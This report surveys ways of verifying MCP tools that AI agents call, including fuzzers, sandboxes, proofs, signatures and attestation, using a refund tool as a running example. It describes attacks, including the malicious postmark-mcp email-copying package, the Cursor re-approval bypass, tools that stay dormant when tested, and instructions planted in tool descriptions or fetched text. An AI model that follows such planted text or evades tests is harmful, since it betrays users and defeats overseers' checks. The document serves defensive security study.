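Most web services have no contract, but many have an OpenAPI description. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (2021) describes Schemathesis, a tool that generates tests from such descriptions using Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python. Schemathesis can test a service written in any language over the web. If the service is written in Python, Schemathesis can call it directly, which is often much faster and lets the tester choose further inputs based on which code has run.

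Some bugs appear only after several requests in the right order. *REST-ler* (2018) introduced a program, later called RESTler, that turns a service's description into sequences of requests. It infers which requests produce values that others need. For the shop, it would infer that a refund must come after creating an order, because the refund needs the `order_id` that creating the order returns.

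*Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes RESTler's full search, which adds every compatible request to every existing sequence, and a faster search, which adds each request to at most one sequence. If each of three requests could follow itself and the others, the full search would produce 81 sequences of four requests, and the faster one at most 3. To find the double refund, the program has to request two refunds of the same order with the same key, and the faster search could easily skip that combination.

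Even if RESTler made both requests, it would probably not detect the problem, because it looks for status codes in the 500s, which indicate a server failure. A server that pays twice and reports success both times would pass. According to *MINER* (2023), RESTler's developers later wrote checkers for several security rules, and Godefroid and colleagues compared the logs of different versions of a service to find changes in behaviour. Neither method would detect a double refund present from the first version unless somebody wrote a rule about refunds.

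Newer programs make more use of the source code when it is available. WuppieFuzz, by Rooijakkers, Nijsten and colleagues (2025), can run with full, partial or no information about the service's internals. More information helps a program reach more of the code, but the program still needs a postcondition to detect a wrong refund.

### Testing tools through their documentation

An agent's tool can work correctly and still fail in use because its documentation leaves something out. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests the tool and its documentation together by giving an agent realistic requests.

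ToolFuzz looks for crashes and wrong answers. To find crashes, it generates arguments that break the tool, and a language model then writes a plausible user request that would lead an agent to use them. To find wrong answers, it writes several versions of the same request, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It then checks whether the agent called the tool with the same arguments each time, whether the tool gave the same output, and whether a language model judges the agent's answer to be close to what it expected. ToolFuzz reports a failure only if all three checks fail.

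The researchers tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 they wrote themselves. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to write test requests directly.

| Method | Requests for crash tests | Different crashes found | Reported wrong answers | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 124 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with the documentation and source code | 20,440 | 42 | 178 | 15 |
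| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 1,156 | 622 |

ToolFuzz found about as many different crashes with far fewer requests. It was much better at finding wrong answers, but 46% of its reports were false alarms, so a person has to read them all.

One confirmed case involved a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. An agent asked for papers from 2020 and received one from 2024 because the documentation did not explain how to search by date. Adding the date syntax fixed the problem. The researchers also had a language model rewrite some documentation using the failures ToolFuzz had found. With a set of file tools, this raised an agent's success rate from 22% to 33%. A rewrite that used the source code but none of the failures reached 32%, so most of the gain did not depend on the tests. The failures seem to have mattered more with a terminal tool, where the success rate was 22% with the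 original documentation, 20% after the rewrite from source code, and 30% after the rewrite that used the failures.

ToolFuzz would not suit `refund_order` well. Each intended refund has a new key and a new `refund_id`, so the first two checks would fail even if everything worked, leaving only the language model's judgment. ToolFuzz also does not report a tool that is wrong in the same way every time, because such a tool passes the first two checks.

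*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses the documentation to find security bugs. If a description says that a tool reads a "file within the workspace", ToFu tries paths that lead outside it. For each tool, a language model chooses from 74 checks for common weaknesses, based on the tool's description and arguments.

When ToFu can observe the running code, it records the files the tool opens and the connections it makes, and compares them with what the check allows. When it can't, the language model first writes a rule for whether the tool should reject a bad input, return something harmless or accept it. ToFu then sends the input and sees whether the tool accepts it. Ananto and colleagues say the model does not act as the judge, but a mistake in this rule can make ToFu report correct behaviour as a bug or miss a real bug.

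The ToFu study started from 13,875 listings of MCP servers and ended with 273 servers that the researchers could install and call. With a minute of testing per tool, ToFu found 508 candidate bugs. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs on 118 of the servers. Of these, 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, 115 repeated unsafe input in the output, and 58 let a caller write misleading log entries. The bugs affected 343 of the servers' 3,405 tools, or about 10%, but the true share is probably higher because ToFu could not test all of the tools.

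ToolFuzz, run on the same 273 servers, reported problems on 92, of which ToFu had also flagged 56. The modest overlap makes sense because ToolFuzz checks for tools that an agent can't use correctly, while ToFu checks for tools that accept dangerous input. ToFu's checks are general, so it would not detect a double refund either.

Tests of single tools also miss faults that involve several. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tested 20 popular agent applications and found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. About 83% of the vulnerabilities required more than one tool. For example, one tool might fetch text that an attacker has written, and another might act on it.

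### Trial runs in a sandbox

An operator can run a server in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, to look for side effects that no reply would reveal. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a system built for MCP servers. SandScope plants unique strings in files, environment variables and arguments, then calls some of the tools and searches the replies for those strings. If a string from a file turns up in a reply, the tool has exposed the file's contents to the model.

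The method works only if the server runs. Of 100 popular repositories, SandScope completed a first scan of 35. Most of the others failed because the software would not build or start. A second scan with more calls worked on 33 of the 35 and found planted strings in replies from 12 servers. Some of these cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated the caller's argument.

Tan and colleagues also compared the servers' stated functions with signs of network use during the second scan:

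| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's description or schema suggests network use | 5 | 14 |
| None does | 4 | 10 |

One of the 4 servers in the bottom row tried to connect to an outside host when SandScope called a tool for desktop configuration. The tool's description may have been incomplete, or SandScope's classifier may have misread it. The 14 servers with no observed activity may have needed a password or a different argument.

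SandScope avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects, such as creating or deleting data. This is sensible on a machine with real data, but it excludes the tools that most need checking, such as `refund_order`. In a controlled test, SandScope also missed 2 of 18 planted problems, both of them programs designed to contact an outside server.

Other sandboxes monitor network traffic more closely. The one in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) runs each server in a container and logs its outgoing web requests. The shop could test the `sends only` clause by making a few hundred test refunds and checking such a log for requests to anyone but the payment provider. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) takes the same approach to file access. Its program infers from a tool's description which files the tool should need, screens the code, and then runs suspicious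 cases with fake credentials.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) provides limited evidence that running a server reveals more than reading its code. A sandbox detected all nine deliberately vulnerable servers in the test set, while static analysis detected only two, but the other seven were written in JavaScript, which the static analyser could not parse properly. The set contained no safe servers, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate.

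A client can't sandbox a remote server, because the operator runs it. Testers can still call the server and see how it responds in its actual configuration, which the source code may not reveal. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 of 640 servers found on the open internet this way, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it reported are now listed in GitHub's security advisories.

### How much do clean tests show?

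Suppose a tool misbehaves on a fraction *p* of calls, at random and independently. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tool misbehaves on 1% of calls:

```
0.99^298 ≈ 0.0500   (just above 5%)
0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495
```

So 299 clean tests would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. By that standard, they rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. Lower rates take many more tests, roughly 3/*p*:

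| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The probability that a tool that passed the tests is bad also depends on how common bad tools are, so the 5% does not measure it. If 13% of tools misbehaved on 1% of calls and the rest never did, about 0.7% of the tools that passed 299 tests would be bad.

Passing all 299 tests may still not be good enough for payments. A tool that fails on 0.5% of calls has a 22% chance of passing them all. If the shop used that tool to make 1,000 refunds a day, about five a day would go wrong.

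The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Property-based tests don't, because the library is designed to favour unusual amounts and repeated keys. This helps find bugs, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often customers will encounter one.

Testing each situation separately solves part of the problem, but only for situations the tester thinks of. Suppose 1% of the shop's calls are retries. A random sample of 299 calls would include only about three. If the tester makes 299 retries instead and all of them work, that rules out a failure rate of 1% among retries, or 0.01% of all calls. A random sample would need almost 30,000 calls to show the same thing.

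Tests run under the same conditions can also miss the same fault, however many there are. For example, if the server deletes keys after a day, 299 retries in one afternoon will all succeed, but a retry two days later will pay the customer again.

Finally, the tool may detect that it is being tested. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that harmful routines can stay dormant while somebody analyses a server before deployment. If a server behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test account, it could pass any number of tests and still fail at any rate in real use.

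### Proving that the code satisfies its contract

In static verification, a program such as Dafny's verifier derives from the source code and the contract the logical conditions that would make the code correct, and tries to prove them. The shop's code might look like this:

```
1  if request_key is in completed:
2      if the order and amount match: return the recorded refund
3      else: return an error
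4  if the order is unpaid, or amount ≤ 0, or amount > paid − refunded:
       return an error
5  refund_id := provider.refund(order_id, amount, request_key)
6  completed[request_key] := (order_id, amount, refund_id)
7  return refund_id and amount
```

The verifier checks each path through the code. For a new refund that reaches line 7, it has to show that `refunded` has grown by exactly `amount`. But the money moves in line 5, inside the payment provider's system, whose code the verifier doesn't have. So the programmer has to write a contract for `provider.refund`, which the verifier accepts without proof.

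A careless assumption about the provider can make the proof almost worthless. If the programmer writes that the provider always pays and replies, the verifier will accept the code. But the provider might pay and then fail to reply, so the server would never reach line 6 and the key would not be recorded. When the agent retries, the server would ask the provider for another refund, and only the provider's own check on the key would prevent a second payment. If the programmer had written that a reply may get lost, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem. The proof also assumes that calls happen one at a time, that the compiler and machine work correctly, and that the server runs the code that the verifier checked.

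Someone who only uses the tool can't produce this kind of proof, but could check one. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the supplier sends a program with a proof that it meets the recipient's definition of safety. The recipient's machine works out from the program what has to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may take a lot of work, but checking it is mechanical, and the recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof.

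An MCP server that users install on their own machines could come with a proof that, for example, it connects only to the payment provider. For a remote server, a proof wouldn't be enough on its own, because the operator could supply a proof about one program and run another.

### Proving that a call is safe

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each call the agent makes, not for the tool. The proof must show that the call will keep within the agent's contracts. These are limits on what the agent may bring about, such as a budget, rather than promises about a tool. The agent works inside a system called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials and is the agent's only way to use the tools. The Airlock checks each proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and refuses the call if the proof is wrong.

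The Airlock has a model D of each tool. D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through or end in state s′. The model must include timeouts, partial results and changes that other people make during the call. If C is the condition that must stay true, the agent has to prove this:

```
for every active state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:
    D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and
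    C(s′) is true for every s′ with D(i, s, s′)
```

Without the first requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because the model would contain no bad outcomes for it. The full version also accounts for delay by requiring the agent to show that the call will still be safe after a stated number of steps in which the Airlock may act and the outside world may change.

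The paper's worked example is an agent that pays merchants within a budget. The shop could use the same design to limit an agent to $500 of refunds a day. The Airlock records each refund in a ledger before asking the provider to make it. If the ledger already lists $460 of refunds for the day, the agent can prove that a $40 refund is safe, but not a $50 one. The entry stays in the ledger even if the request times out, because the provider may still pay.

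Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C remains true at every moment, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. They have also checked their proofs in Lean. But they assume, rather than prove, that the model covers everything the real tool can do and that the ledger remains a correct description of the world. For payments, they state what this requires for each entry *j*:

```
amount charged(j)  ≤  limit given to the provider(j)  ≤  amount in the ledger(j)
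```

The first inequality depends on the provider. The Airlock's routine ensures the second by writing to the ledger first. If both hold for every entry, the total charged can't exceed the ledger total, which the contract keeps within the budget.

The guarantee protects the budget against only one of the two faults in `refund_order`. If the provider reports success without paying, the ledger records $50 and the provider charges nothing. Both inequalities hold and the budget is safe, but the customer gets no refund. If the provider pays $50 twice under one entry, the first inequality is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The example relies on the provider to recognise a repeated identifier and not pay again. That is essentially the claim the shop wanted to check in the tool's description, "Safe to retry with the same key".

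| Proof | What it covers | Assumptions about the environment | Assumptions about outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static verification | The server's code, for all inputs | The verifier, compiler and machine are correct, and the server runs the verified code | They keep the contracts that the programmer wrote for them |
| Proof-carrying code | The program the user receives | The checker is correct, and its rules match how the machine runs programs | They behave as the safety rules assume, if those rules depend on them |
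| Proof-Carrying Contracts | Each call the agent makes | The checker and Airlock are correct, and the agent can't bypass them | The models include everything they can do, and the provider respects its limits |

Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work, so there are no figures yet for how often an agent can find a proof in time or how much useful work it completes. Better theorem provers would help agents find proofs in time, but they can't show that a payment company behaves as modelled. The paper suggests using evidence from verification or testing for that. Without the company's source code, the shop could only repeat refunds in a test account, with the usual limits of such tests.

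## How does an agent know that the tool it calls is the one that was checked?

A test or proof applies only to the version of the server that somebody examined. If an agent's operator makes 299 clean test refunds on Monday and the server's developer releases an update on Tuesday, the tests are evidence about Monday's program. Three things can change, and a change in one may leave no trace in the others:

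| What changes | Who can change it | Example for refund_order |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The server's developer or operator | The description no longer includes "Safe to retry" |
| The code | The same people, or the author of a library the server uses | The server starts to ignore the request key |
| The remote service the code calls | The payment provider | The provider deletes keys after a day instead of a month |

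### Storing a hash of the definition

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's tool list to change over time but gives clients little help in noticing a change. The standard fields of a tool definition don't include a version number, hash or signature. The specification recommends but doesn't require that a server that supports change notifications send them to subscribed clients. A client may also cache the list, for five minutes in the specification's example. When the client calls a tool, it sends the tool's name and arguments but not which version of the definition the model read, so even an honest server can't detect that an agent is relying on an old description.

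The client can detect changes itself by storing a hash of the whole definition when the user approves it and comparing it with a new hash each time it fetches the list. If one word has changed, the hashes will differ. Before hashing, the client has to put the definition into a standard form, because two JSON texts with the same content can differ in spacing and field order. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) solves the same problem for signed documents by sorting the field names. The client should also fetch the list with the agent's own credentials, since the specification lets a server show different tools to callers with different permissions.

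The hash covers only the description's text, so it stays the same if the server starts to ignore the request key and the description's claim of safe retries becomes false.

### An approval tied to a name

A project in the code editor Cursor can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and ignored later changes to the command. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace it with a harmful one under the same name. Cursor would then run the new command without asking, every time the colleague opened the project.

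Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, released 13 days after the researchers reported it. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now makes Cursor ask the user for approval again. The public vulnerability record, CVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needed permission to change the shared project or files on the user's machine.

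This protects the text of the configuration but not everything the text refers to. If the command downloads and starts the newest version of a package, the package can change while the command stays the same.

### A package that began to copy email

The postmark-mcp package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, was a server that let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi found 15 versions had worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside server. Postmark gave the same account and said it had no involvement with the package, which was impersonating it. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also identifies 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

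The amount of stolen email is unknown. Koi suggested that about 300 organisations were affected, but this was a guess based on 1,500 weekly downloads and an assumption that 20% were in active use. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates this tool's upload to 15 September and its malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The fifteen clean versions before it covered only two days, so they were weak evidence that the tool was safe.

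Koi reports that nothing else changed in 1.0.16, so a stored hash of the tool's definition would still have matched. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15, telling the installer to keep using exactly that version, would not have received the extra line. But a user who first installed the package at 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious version. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

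Pinning has other limits. The user has to pin both the server and the libraries it depends on. A server may also load code from elsewhere when it starts. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who replaces such code after a user has approved the server. A pinned server also doesn't receive security fixes until somebody checks and approves a newer version.

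Reading the source code before installing a package is useful only if the package was made from that source. Koi found that the developer of postmark-mcp had taken the code from Postmark's official repository and added the malicious line before publishing it. Such a difference is easy to detect if the developer makes the build reproducible, so that anyone who builds the package from the same source gets exactly the same file. An independent person can then compare the hash of their own build with that of the published package. A mismatch would have shown that postmark-mcp did not come from the official source. But if the developer had published the extra line in the source too, the hashes would have matched, and somebody would have had to read the code to find it.

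### What a signature establishes

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. A client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected every version of postmark-mcp, including the harmless ones, because Postmark didn't publish the package. If the client had instead trusted the key of the developer who did, it would have accepted the harmful version, 1.0.16.

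*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* tests what harm a validly signed tool can do. One of its tools reads text from scanned documents, but a hidden routine also keeps data from earlier calls and adds it to the next request to the tool's usual online service. The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that can block transfers to unlisted addresses. The data still leaked through the permitted address in all three trials of each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations. The `sends only` clause in the refund contract has the same weakness, because it limits who receives data but not which data they receive.

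The paper's own defence runs each call in temporary copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, without trying to judge the code. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences they tried.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures and version numbers to MCP's tool definitions. The publisher signs the name, description, schemas, version and required permissions together. The client rejects a definition with an invalid signature, and otherwise compares it with the one the user approved:

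| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A tool it hasn't seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version, unchanged | Continues |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on its policy |

An old version of a tool with a known bug still has a valid signature, so checking the signature alone won't catch a switch back to it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking before every call that the version hasn't reverted to an earlier one. The framework's signed records also include a hash of the tool's dependencies, and a log keeps every record.

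ETDI is meant to prevent "rug pulls", in which a supplier changes a tool after the user has approved it. Its example is a wallpaper tool whose supplier changes the server's code to search the user's documents, but still calls it version 1.0. Bhatt and colleagues say the basic problem is that the supplier can change this code without the client noticing. ETDI doesn't solve this if the supplier leaves the tool's definition alone, because the client still sees the approved version and continues. The definition can include a hash of the server's API specification, so that a change to the specification requires a new version. But the supplier also writes the specification, and could leave it alone while the server starts to ignore the request key. ETDI can therefore detect a changed definition, but the claim that it mitigates rug pulls is too strong for changes in code.

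Metere's system has a similar limit. Metere acknowledges that a permitted tool can change its behaviour while the server's identity remains valid, and leaves this to a separate monitor. The server publishes a signed statement ("attested" in the paper's title means signed) of its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, and the client checks this before using any tools. The client also keeps a list of permitted tools, so a tool that the server adds later isn't automatically available. In one test, a language model made up 27,025 names to get around the list and the client refused them all, as expected, since only exact matches pass. Public servers don't yet publish these statements, so the system relies on a signed configuration on the client's side to use Google's Gmail server.

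### What the MCP registry checks

Shen and colleagues' taxonomy of MCP threats includes missing integrity verification. Publishers don't sign definitions, clients don't store hashes or pin versions, and there is no permanent public record of changes. Other entries cover servers that impersonate others, compromised packages, and tools that change after approval. In one scenario, an attacker buys a trusted server's expired web domain, so clients connect to the attacker's server at the old address. The taxonomy includes only threats for which the researchers found documented evidence, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

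The official MCP Registry, a public list of servers that is still in preview, mainly addresses identity. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher has to log in through GitHub or prove control of a web domain, and the server's registered name must begin with that account or domain. The remaining checks depend on how the publisher distributes the server, as Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* and the publishing guide explain:

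| Form of server | What the registry checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| npm, PyPI or NuGet package | The package contains the server's registered name | What the code does |
| Container image | A label in the image matches the registered name | What the code does |
| MCPB file (a downloadable bundle) | The entry includes a hash of the file | Whether the hash is correct, which clients check before installation |
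| Remote server | The publisher controls the registered name | Whether the publisher controls the server's address |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry leaves security scanning to package registries and other server directories. Under its moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". According to the MCP FAQ, a publisher can't change the entry for a published version. But the entry for a remote server gives an address, and the operator can still change the code that runs there.

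The developer of postmark-mcp controlled the npm package and so could have passed the registry's check. The registered name would have begun with the developer's GitHub account instead of Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed the difference.

The identity checks have also had bugs. According to an advisory on releasealert.dev, versions of the registry before 1.7.9 accepted a container image without checking its label if the image's host was limiting requests. Another advisory, in GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package*, describes how someone who controlled one copy of the registry could publish under another person's GitHub name on a different copy.

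### Checking a server on somebody else's machine

A client can't pin the code of a remote server or compute its hash, because the code is on the operator's machine. Remote attestation is a way to get evidence about it. *TrustMee* (2026) defines this as a mechanism in which one system sends evidence of its state to a remote verifier. For the shop's server, it could work like this:

1. An auditor reads the source code, builds the server and publishes the hash of the result.
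2. The operator starts the server in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, on a processor that supports attestation.
3. The processor's firmware computes a hash of the enclave's initial code and data, and signs it with a key specific to the hardware.
4. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the auditor's.
5. The client makes sure that its connection ends inside the enclave, so that the operator can't show it one server and connect it to another.

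Comparing the hash of the program running on a remote server with the auditor's hash would fill a gap left by proofs about such servers, where the operator could prove one program correct and run another. The build must be reproducible, or the hashes might not match even when the server runs the audited code. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce such builds, notes that auditing the source and compiling it takes more time and expertise than most users have. Every update, however small, also needs a new reference hash.

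The basic hash covers only the code present at the start, not code that the server loads later. Intel's TDX has four additional registers that can be updated at runtime and could record such code. The client also has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

Here is how the safeguards would handle one change of each type:

| Safeguard | New description | One added line of server code | Provider deletes keys sooner |
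|---|---|---|---|
| Stored hash of the definition | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Publisher's signature | Detects it unless the publisher signed the change | Same, if the signature covers the code | Misses it |
| Pinned version of a local package | Keeps the old text, if it is in the package | Keeps the old code | Misses it |
| Reproducible build | Detects text that isn't in the published source | Detects a line that isn't in the published source | Misses it |
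| Hardware attestation | Detects it if the text is part of the measured code | Detects it | Misses it |

None of them detects the change at the payment provider, because the provider's systems are outside both the package and the enclave. The operator would have to repeat the tests from time to time, including some retries after a delay.

### When does an update need fresh approval?

Asking the user about every change is safe in principle, but people stop reading frequent requests. Shen and colleagues list this approval fatigue as a threat in its own right, since an attacker can hide a harmful request among routine ones. A contract could reduce the number of requests by separating two decisions. A person decides whether the promised behaviour is acceptable, while tests provide evidence that the code keeps the promise. Under Liskov and Wing's replacement rule, the person needs to decide again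 only if the new contract requires more of the caller or promises less. The procedure might be:

```
when an update arrives:
1  if the publisher or the server's address is new:
       treat it as a new tool
2  search for a call that the old contract allows and the new one refuses,
   or an outcome that the new contract allows and the old one forbids
       if the search finds one, or is inconclusive: ask for approval
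3  if the code may have changed:
       repeat the tests in a sandbox, and block the update if any fail
4  store the new version and its hashes
```

If an update makes `refund_order` refuse refunds after 30 days, the search in step 2 might find a $50 request on a 31-day-old order for which the customer has paid $80 and received $30 back. If the update makes the tool email a receipt, the search would find an outcome that includes a message to the customer. In both cases the client can show the user the specific difference, which is more helpful than a notice that the definition has changed. An automated solver could do this search for simple arithmetic conditions like these, but for more complex contracts the result would sometimes be inconclusive.

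A malicious supplier would presumably leave the contract unchanged, so step 3 has to catch cases like postmark-mcp. A contract for an email tool could require that messages go only to the recipients named in the call. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp copied every email, so a single test that recorded outgoing messages would have revealed the extra recipient. If the code had copied only one email in a thousand, or waited a month before copying any, it would probably have passed. The sandbox is necessary because starting the new program may be enough for the attack to succeed, as in the Cursor case.

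A new description needs its own check even if the contract is the same, because the model will read the new text and someone may have put instructions in it.

Without attestation, a client can't see when a remote server's code changes, so step 3 has to run on a schedule. If the shop makes 1,000 refund calls a day and 1% of them are retries, a server that stops recognising keys just after a daily test could give about ten customers a second refund before the next test.

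## What do contracts cost, and can they be learned?

Somebody has to write the contract for `refund_order` and update it when the tool changes, and checking it adds time to each call. If the client also shows the contract to the model, this uses tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. Programmers have used contracts for decades, so there is reasonable evidence about the work of writing and updating them and the time needed to check them, although most of it comes from ordinary programs rather than tools for agents.

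### Writing a contract

Few programmers write contracts. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) searched for open-source projects that used them in Eiffel, in Java with JML, or in C# with Code Contracts. They found 44 projects that officially used JML, but only 6 had at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5% of their elements. Across all three languages, the search produced 21 projects, which the researchers believed were practically all the public ones of significant size.

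The programmers on those projects wrote a fair number of contracts. In 14 of the 21, at least 35% of public routines had a precondition or postcondition. Most of the conditions were very simple, though:

| | C# | Java | Eiffel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions that check for a missing value | 80–96% | 88–100% | 36–93% |
| Postconditions that use `old` | Almost none | 2–3% at most | Up to 39% |

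For `refund_order`, the input schema already rejects a missing amount. The most important line of its contract, `refunded = old refunded + amount`, uses `old`, which the C# and Java programmers hardly ever used. In all three languages, programmers almost never wrote preconditions or postconditions of the form "for every order".

Meyer is more optimistic. In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), he called the idea that real programmers don't write contracts a "canard", citing a study by Chalin in which programmers who had a notation and a method for contracts used them naturally. Both findings can be true if the notation makes the difference. MCP doesn't provide one, since a tool definition has no field for a contract.

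*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) measured what more complete contracts add. It used 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of lists, tables and trees that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years and that already had simple contracts. One of its routines inserts a list into another list after a movable cursor. The original postcondition checked that the result had the right length and that the cursor hadn't moved. When the cursor was before the first element, inserting "un" into "fold" produced "funold" instead of "unfold". This result passed the original check because its length was right, but it failed the researchers' version, which specified the whole sequence.

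They then ran the same kind of random tests against both sets of contracts, for 1,680 hours in total.

| | Original contracts | Stronger contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults in the code | 48 | 103 |
| Faults in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |
| Size of the contracts relative to the code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

The stronger contracts had no faults of their own, partly because the researchers had already corrected them in preliminary tests. Testing found 110 different faults in the code, 62 of them only with the stronger contracts, and the library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 as bugs to fix. A program expanded frame conditions and similar annotations into full checks, which Eiffel programmers rarely write by hand, and these checks caught 11 of the faults.

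The stronger contracts took one person about five weeks to write and exposed about four faults per working day of writing. In a smaller experiment, a bachelor's student spent 8 hours learning the method and about 50 hours adding contracts to a C# library that had none. Adding them took about 23 minutes for each of the 133 public routines. The servers that DCIChecker examined had about nine tools each, so writing contracts for one server would take three to four hours at the student's rate.

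This estimate is probably too low for tools like `refund_order`. Everything that matters about a list is in the computer's memory, and most programmers already agree on what a list should do. The refund contract also has to describe a payment provider, retries and outgoing messages. Still, the estimate is hours or days rather than years.

### The cost of a complete proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort for each part:

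| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Writing the abstract specification of what the kernel should do | 4 person-months |
| Setting up a more detailed, executable specification | 3 person-months |
| Proving that the kernel meets the specification | 11 person-years |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years, because the tools and libraries already existed. The whole project cost $362 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives $1,000 per line as an industry rule of thumb for a conventional high-level security certification, which doesn't require such a proof.

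Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4, complains in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025) that other researchers often misquote these figures, for example by giving 200,000 lines of proof when people wrote 165,000 and software generated the rest. He also objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, because the size of the specification matters more. He cites a study by Matichuk and colleagues that found that a proof's size grows with the square of the size of the statement. On that basis, a contract twice as long would need a proof four times as long. If an author could split a server's contract into *k* independent parts of equal size, the total length of the proofs would fall to about 1/*k* of the original. The parts would rarely be fully independent, since tools such as `refund_order` and one for changing prices use the same records.

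### Keeping a contract up to date

Estler and colleagues found that contracts changed much less often than the code they described. Project revisions in which programmers changed a routine's code alone were far more common than revisions in which they changed a routine's code and its contract together. The contracts can't have been badly out of date, because programmers run them during testing and a false one causes an error, a safeguard that tool descriptions lack.

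A stable contract takes little work to maintain, but it may be stable because it is weak. A check for a missing value will remain valid through almost any rewrite of the code. A full contract for `refund_order` would presumably need more attention, for example whenever the shop changed how long it stored request keys. When programmers did change a contract, they added conditions more often than they removed them. For an agent's tool, a stricter precondition would need new approval.

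A proof takes more work to maintain, since developers have to repair every part of it that a change affects. For seL4, proving a faster route for messages between programs took five person-months. Making the abstract specification deterministic, so that the team could prove that programs can't learn each other's secrets, took 18.5 person-months. The team left some optimisations unproved because each brought only a small gain. The proved message route took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the fastest unproved version.

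### Checking it at run time

Polikarpova and colleagues expected their stronger contracts to slow the tests down, because checking a whole list means going through every element. But in the same length of time, the library completed 42.5 million tests with the original contracts and 44.4 million with the stronger ones, so there was no overall slowdown. Some classes did slow down a lot. For one that represents ranges of integers, the number of completed tests fell from 4.3 million to 0.9 million. The researchers suspect that the stronger contracts had little effect on overall speed because random tests mostly create small lists.

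For `refund_order`, the monitor would do the arithmetic almost instantly and spend most of its time waiting for the payment provider's records. Comparing every other order before and after the call would take longer as the shop grew.

### What the model has to read

A monitor can check a contract that the model hasn't read. But a model given the tool's limits should make fewer bad calls, so somebody has to decide how much of that information to put in the description.

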